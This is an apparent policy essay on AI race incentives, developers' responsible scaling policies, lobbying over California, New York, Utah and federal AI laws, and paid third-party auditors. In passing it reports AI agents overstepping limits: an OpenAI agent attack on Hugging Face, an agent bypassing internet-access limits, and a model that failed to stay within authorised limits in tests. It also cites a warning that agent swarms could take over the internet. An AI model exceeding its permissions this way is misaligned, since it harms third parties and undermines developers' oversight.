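Each firm expects to earn more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and expect $6.5 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. A firm that trusted its rival to test would test too only if each untested release had more than a 37.5 percent chance of causing the accident. For a firm to test when its rival didn't, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would make the same choices if the accident also did $500 billion of damage to everyone else.

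If releasing an untested model always brought a $5 billion fine, testing would be the better choice in every case. Both firms would be better off with such a law, so a developer can want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, extended this kind of game to firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two costs:

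- Slowing down together costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, because each also benefits from the other's restraint.
- Slowing down alone costs (1 − g)α.

When the risk of disaster is below the lower threshold, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Above the upper threshold, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the two, each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm that can hide its newest models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

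The model assumes that both firms know the risk. Real developers disagree about how large the risk is, and the one that thinks it is smallest has the most reason to race.

### What developers did under pressure

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in 2023. The May 2025 version still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

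Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release early is greatest.

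In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Any developer could make this argument about its rivals, and if they all accepted it, nobody would pause. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But it turned a future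 standard for protecting models from theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it largely judges its own progress. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

OpenAI stopped some work that summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios reported. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

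So a developer in a close race will sometimes give up weeks of training or a product launch. But the danger was already public, another attack could have been very costly, and customers have little use for a model that ignores limits. OpenAI also began releasing another model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two pauses. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay while its rivals carried on.

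### Whether a public mission helps

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures meant to temper the profit motive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

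The structure could matter if it changed what directors count as a loss. In the release game, a developer that counted $50 billion of harm to other people as its own loss would test regardless of what its rival did. The rival could still release early and expect $14.4 billion, while the careful firm would expect $3.6 billion and have to explain the difference to its investors.

A company's mission can also give it a reason to race its rivals. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its policy that responsible developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can conclude that keeping up with them serves the public best. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with"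 the trust, so it doesn't need the trust's consent.

### Experts who don't know the answer

Regulators have often known less than the companies they oversaw, as they did with DuPont and BP. But AI developers often don't know how dangerous their own products are.

Anthropic's announcement reports, for example, that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

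DuPont's regulators could have learned a great deal from its files, but an AI regulator that read all of a developer's files might learn only that the company was unsure of the risks. The regulator would need experts who could run their own tests, and such experts are expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that paid around $400,000.

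### Companies that ask for limits

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

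A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He proposed evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about alignment from the weaker models of the time, but argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

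Critics have noted how well this would suit Anthropic. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere but put his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted the rules would burden new companies far more than established ones. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

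The release game helps explain why the request can't establish developers' motives. Even with no chance of an accident, each firm would earn $10 billion if both waited and $8 billion if both rushed. Developers could therefore profit from a joint slowdown whether or not they feared an accident, and they may well be motivated by both profit and fear. Companies have also asked for rules before, as Philip Morris did on tobacco and American producers on CFCs.

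It is more informative to look at which rules a company supports and who would bear the cost. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. This is some evidence of sincerity, though giving evaluators access costs much less than a long delay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic already published such reports, so the reporting duty would cost its rivals more. But a rule that suits one company can still protect the public. Whether rules would burden newcomers also depends on the details. California's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with large revenues.

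The employees' letter is a clearer break with the past. DuPont's neighbours heard nothing about PFOA from its employees for decades.

### A contest between states

Many governments now see AI as nearly a matter of national survival, which they rarely thought about leaded petrol or cigarettes. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. A government that believes this is less inclined to restrain its own companies.

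Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, called the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to stay ahead. He argued that it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replied that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially. He argued that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he cited concerns environmental regulation.
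3. A faster country is a safer one. He replied that weak oversight spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone, including its enemies.

If every country follows the same reasoning, he concluded, all of them become less safe.

Those who think the race is real reply that one country's restraint doesn't bind the others. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment towards superintelligence. It argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

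Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with losing. Both race if they think it less serious and are closely matched. In intermediate cases, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

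On this model, Abiri's best evidence seems to support both sides. If leads vanish within months, winning is worth less, which leaves more room for an agreement. But the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly equal, so a small gap also makes it riskier to pause alone. The objection about China is therefore fairly strong against a long pause by one country, but much weaker against a duty to publish test results or report incidents, which would take developers little time.

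The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar fear by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and it regulated gases that scientists could detect in the air. By contrast, the column in The New Indian Express pointed out that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. An agreement on the speed of AI development would therefore need inspections or monitoring equipment, and distrust would make these hard to negotiate. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

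Rivalry doesn't always reduce controls. Fortune reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls. A government that treats AI as a strategic asset may restrict who can use it but do little to make companies build it safely. But some legislators put safety first. The lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

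### Harm that nobody could pay for

Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth nearly $1 trillion could in theory pay for that, but its shares would lose much of their value as soon as the claims arrived. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or people permanently lost control of it, no payment could undo the harm.

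The harm from AI could exceed what any company is worth, which is an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. Waiting for a disaster before regulating also becomes more dangerous. Congress strengthened the drug laws after two disasters, but that approach works only if society can recover from the first disaster and learn from it.

The evidence that AI could do such harm is much weaker than the evidence on lead or tobacco. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. Roussel and colleagues cited surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Fear of an unlimited loss could also be used to justify almost any rule, including one that mainly protects established companies,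 so legislators need to ask how much a proposed rule would reduce the danger.

### Rules that take two years

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year rulemaking, so an agency that began writing a rule for systems that could complete one-hour tasks would finish it when they could complete 64-hour tasks.

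The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gave seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which would mean growth of about 11 and 28 times over two years. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Success half the time isn't enough for most real work, and a model that can complete a task 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

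Still, rules have already fallen behind. In July 2022 the British government proposed to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself. ChatGPT appeared that November and raised doubts about whether this was enough. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful systems, but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its record.

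Some rules go out of date much faster than others. A single change in training methods can make a compute threshold a poor measure of danger, whereas a duty to report break-ins stays just as useful as agents become able to work for longer. The speed of AI development also gives companies a new advantage, since a developer that delays a rule by a year may by then have replaced every model the rule was written for.

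### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about incentives and information apply well to AI developers. They have strong reasons to delay costly precautions, and they control most of the evidence about their models. Governments should therefore expect developers, even those whose leaders are sincerely worried, to show some of the same behaviour as carmakers and chemical companies did.

The record is a poor guide to how much time regulators will have with AI. They had decades to correct their mistakes about lead and could wait for independent scientists to measure the harm. With AI, they may have to act on weaker evidence and revise their rules often, which gives companies more chances to influence them. Penalties imposed after harm occurs are also less dependable when the worst harms might be irreversible, so checks before a company trains or releases a model matter more. Drug approval is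 the closest precedent, but a drug stays the same while regulators study it, and its trials don't usually endanger people outside them. An AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as an OpenAI agent did.

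## What have AI companies done to shape the law, and has it worked?

Most laws on frontier AI are less than two years old, so nobody has yet been able to measure what companies gained by lobbying over them in the way Kang did for energy policy. Researchers have instead interviewed experts, counted the tactics described in news reports and analysed what companies send to agencies. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing what companies asked for with what legislators enacted.

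### What researchers have counted

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and remedies officials discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by offering a company's own safety policy as a model for the law.

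Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Companies using rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought such rules hardly mattered as a barrier when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy yet.

These opinions come from a small group of experts, chosen partly for convenience, and predate every American state law on frontier AI. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. If they couldn't agree on its purpose, they would have had trouble agreeing on which outcomes counted as capture.

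*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "capture mechanisms" and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or strained interpretation of existing laws. Forty-nine of the articles included a familiar argument for the company's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

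The total is weak evidence of how much capture there is. The list of mechanisms includes sponsoring a conference, overstating what a product can do and complaining about unfair rules, none of which necessarily changes a law. Two researchers read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they picked no mechanism in common, though they later settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Birhane and her colleagues called their study descriptive and did not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

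Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI and counted the sources each one cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more law and more government documents than the businesses did. Tran and colleagues saw little sign that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through the information they provide.

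This is only partly reassuring, because information capture, as Wagner described it, works through sheer volume, which a comparison of comments of equal length can't detect. A company's most useful information may also come from its own unpublished tests, leaving it no source to cite. Many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule, so the researchers couldn't check whether any comment had made a difference.

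*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use safety research to argue against regulation. It notes that companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous in their voluntary policies, but as immature when legislators propose binding rules. OpenAI called such tests "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic cited their immaturity in 2024 as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The two claims aren't strictly inconsistent, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions without being good enough to decide a lawsuit. Yew and Judge worry that officials who wait for the science to mature will rely on voluntary rules in the meantime, and that the companies fund much of the science. They do not argue that the safety work is worthless.

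### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut its model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

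AI companies took different positions on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that it would slow progress and that Congress should regulate instead. Yew and Judge recounted that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Among other things, it objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to penalties for poor precautions when no harm had yet occurred. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and cut back the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

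The changes did not satisfy the other companies. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow measure "with all their might". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which doesn't meet that objection, since it uses the same compute threshold and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. But SB 53 demands less of developers. It relies on safety plans and incident reports, and doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model.

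This suggests that the burden on companies, or their opposition to it, mattered more than the veto message implied. But Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice in the meantime, and their report recommended starting with transparency. If he really doubted that anyone could define an unreasonable risk, he might have made the same two decisions without any lobbying.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as complying with the state's, and the law allows something similar for incident reports. The largest developers already published safety plans, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had predicted this, saying that a big company may want the law to copy what it already does so that it avoids new costs and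 its competitors have to catch up.

### New York's RAISE Act and the three tests of capture

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had worked in the technology industry. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025, and the amended law is much closer to California's:

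| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Requires the ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Requires a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. They are the best candidate for regulatory capture among the American laws, because the text changed late, in private talks, and mostly in the direction companies wanted. Proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's three tests would take much more evidence.

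It might be in the public interest to forbid developers to release models that their own tests suggest could help kill many people. But the ban might have been too vague to enforce, or might have led developers to test less so that they had no bad results to explain. Both objections are plausible, but nobody has tested them because no state has ever had such a ban in force.

The claim more easily meets the requirement that the law shifted toward the industry. Companies would much rather publish a plan than face a ban, and they prefer smaller fines. But the amendments weren't entirely one-sided. They created a state office to oversee developers and kept New York's 72-hour deadline instead of adopting California's 15-day one.

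The hardest claim to prove is that the industry caused the shift. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill, and a super PAC they backed had already announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. But Hochul also had her own reasons to match California. Nearly identical rules in two big states are easier to comply with and harder to attack as a patchwork, and President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she acted. No public record shows what she would have done without the lobbying.

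So the episode shows influence, and probably weak capture if the original ban would have worked. It is hardly strong capture, because a duty to report incidents within three days is better than relying on the press to learn about them.

### The campaign to override state laws

Companies can avoid fighting each state by asking Congress for pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

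The complaint about conflicting rules has some substance. Matt Schruers, the group's president, pointed to state laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That argument applies much less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which closely resemble each other and put their main duties on a handful of very large developers.

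Supporters of pre-emption have tried several routes since 2025:

1. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.
2. Late that year, Republicans tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the whole bill if they did, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, and the attempt failed.
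3. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.
4. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
5. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

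None of these steps produced a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued throughout that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Yet threats can work without a statute. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people. The privacy group complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the state had already postponed it once.

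The evidence is clearer in Utah. HB 286, a Republican bill, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Because this pressure came from a government, it is capture only if the industry brought it about, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

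The industry also lost some of these fights. In Connecticut, the trade group opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

### Where pre-emption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not overridden any state AI law. The main proposal to do so comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, published in June 2026, would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years and written some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.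 They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get other state measures struck down.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two members introduced in July, is narrower. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them in three areas: risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. But those areas are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so states would lose much of their power over frontier developers.

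On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this. It proposes "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days, for example, ordinary preemption would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline. Floor preemption would replace only California's, because New York's is stricter than the federal one.

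A floor gives companies much less of what they wanted, because states could still pass stricter laws that companies would have to follow. Deciding which of two different laws is more protective could also lead to years of legal disputes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has not released the full text and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, but Trump could veto the bill.

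Companies have spent about a year and a half seeking pre-emption without getting it, and the leading bill has moved away from what they want. They may still have gained something from the delay. Utah, for example, has no frontier law, though Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, HB 286. At a panel on 1 December, he criticised the idea of a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

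### Exemption and delay in Europe

European legislators began work on the AI Act in 2021, and companies pressed for changes throughout. That year, Google asked for open-source software to be exempt. The final Act exempts free and open-source systems, except in categories such as high-risk uses. Yew and Judge treat this as a company getting what it asked for. Independent programmers and nonprofit groups also wanted an exemption, so it might have passed without Google.

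Mistral, a French AI startup, sought a larger exemption from the EU AI Act in 2023. Cédric O, who had criticised technology companies as France's minister for digital affairs, later lobbied on Mistral's behalf for a provision that would have freed it from the Act's requirements. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case independently. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The European Parliament resisted. The lobbying narrowed the final Act, but the Act kept binding duties for these models, with the strictest ones for the most capable.

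Industry got more of what it wanted after the Act passed. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and the aircraft maker Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. In November, the European Commission proposed a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to start, according to the National Law Review. These rules cover uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The Omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

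The companies got a pause of 12 to 16 months, which is a good part of what they wanted, but other factors contributed too. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that firms need in order to comply, and enforcing the rules without them would have helped no one. Companies sit on those bodies, though in 17 interviews only one expert suspected that some might be slowing the work down on purpose. European leaders also worried that their economy was falling behind America's. The Omnibus also added restrictions, banning AI-generated sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented.

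Frontier developers gained less from the delay than companies that sell or use AI for hiring and lending, because the Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### Buying elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter ones, had money from Anthropic and its chief executive. In the midterm elections of November 2026, according to NDTV Profit, they did as follows:

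| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Share of candidates who won | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Leading the Future looks far more successful, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Suppose, with invented odds, that 40 of its candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40 percent chance. About 41 would then be expected to win even if its spending had no effect.

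Suppose each of Public First's 17 candidates started with an even chance. If the money had no effect, an average of 8.5 would win. If it raised each candidate's chance to 60 percent, the average would be 10.2, which is close to the actual result. Public First could therefore have changed more races despite its lower win rate. But at least ten of the 17 would win almost a third of the time even if the money had no effect, so its record doesn't show that the money worked either.

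The effect of political spending is not much easier to judge in individual races. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June after Leading the Future put $8 million toward defeating him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Leading the Future claimed a victory, and it may have been right. But Public First spent nearly twice as much and its candidate still lost, so voters may simply have preferred another Democrat.

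In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost in a heavily Republican state, one of the biggest upsets of the year. Advertising has more room to change minds in a primary, where the candidates share a party and many voters know little about them. In a general election for the Senate, voters can go by party label, and $4.1 million buys a small part of what they see and hear. This suggests the spending had a better chance of mattering in the New York primary, but nobody knows how either race would have gone without it.

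A super PAC may care less about winning one seat than about deterring other legislators. If defeating Bores made a hundred others afraid to sponsor an AI bill, $8 million would be cheap. Early signs suggest it didn't have that effect. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in his Utah primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Leading the Future also lost some support because of its attack on Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

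### Money for stricter rules

Public First's spending is industry influence too. Anthropic, which sells AI models, helped pay for a campaign to elect people who would write rules for companies like itself. Those rules would probably cost Anthropic less than they would cost some of its competitors. If they also kept out newcomers without making anyone safer, the result would be entry-barrier capture, even if the donors were sincere.

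There is little sign of this so far, since the state laws largely spare newcomers. Anthropic's donations also went against what most of its industry wanted, so they gave legislators some protection from the other side. But a legislator who votes for a rule because Public First might help her next campaign, or against it because Leading the Future might attack her, is responding to a few companies and rich individuals rather than to the merits of the rule.

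### Did money work better when voters weren't looking?

If Culpepper is right about salience, companies should do best on questions few voters follow. Some of the record fits this. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote came after weeks of public argument, but the RAISE amendments came out of private talks that few voters followed. The letter that stopped Utah's bill went to one state senator.

SB 1047 seems to fit this pattern, even though it was the most famous AI bill in the country when Newsom vetoed it. It was famous mainly among people who work on AI, and a California governor probably couldn't have lost his job over it.

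By November 2026 that had changed. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. As attention rose, donors got less loyalty for their money. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates who received most from the group, called for federal "guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than the super PAC.

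He may be right about how they vote in public. But most of the decisions in this record that helped companies were about amendments, deadlines and vetoes, and a donor who can get a meeting may still influence those. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, so Leading the Future could get much of what it wants if 41 senators withhold their votes.

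## Can auditors keep a firm within bounds when the firm pays them?

A government without enough inspectors can require companies to hire third-party auditors, which are bodies outside both the firm and the government that check whether the firm complies with a rule. Such auditors already check company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets. The firms pay, and an agency with a small staff can draw on specialists it couldn't employ. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a single pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants.

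The firm usually chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor who reports honestly will lose a client worth $200,000 in future profit. The government re-checks one report in five, and an auditor caught lying loses a licence worth $600,000. The expected cost of lying is $120,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of honesty, so an auditor that cares only about money will lie. If the client couldn't dismiss the auditor, an honest report would cost the auditor nothing, and the same checks would be enough to deter lying.

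### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this idea on factories in Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator.

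Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

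1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

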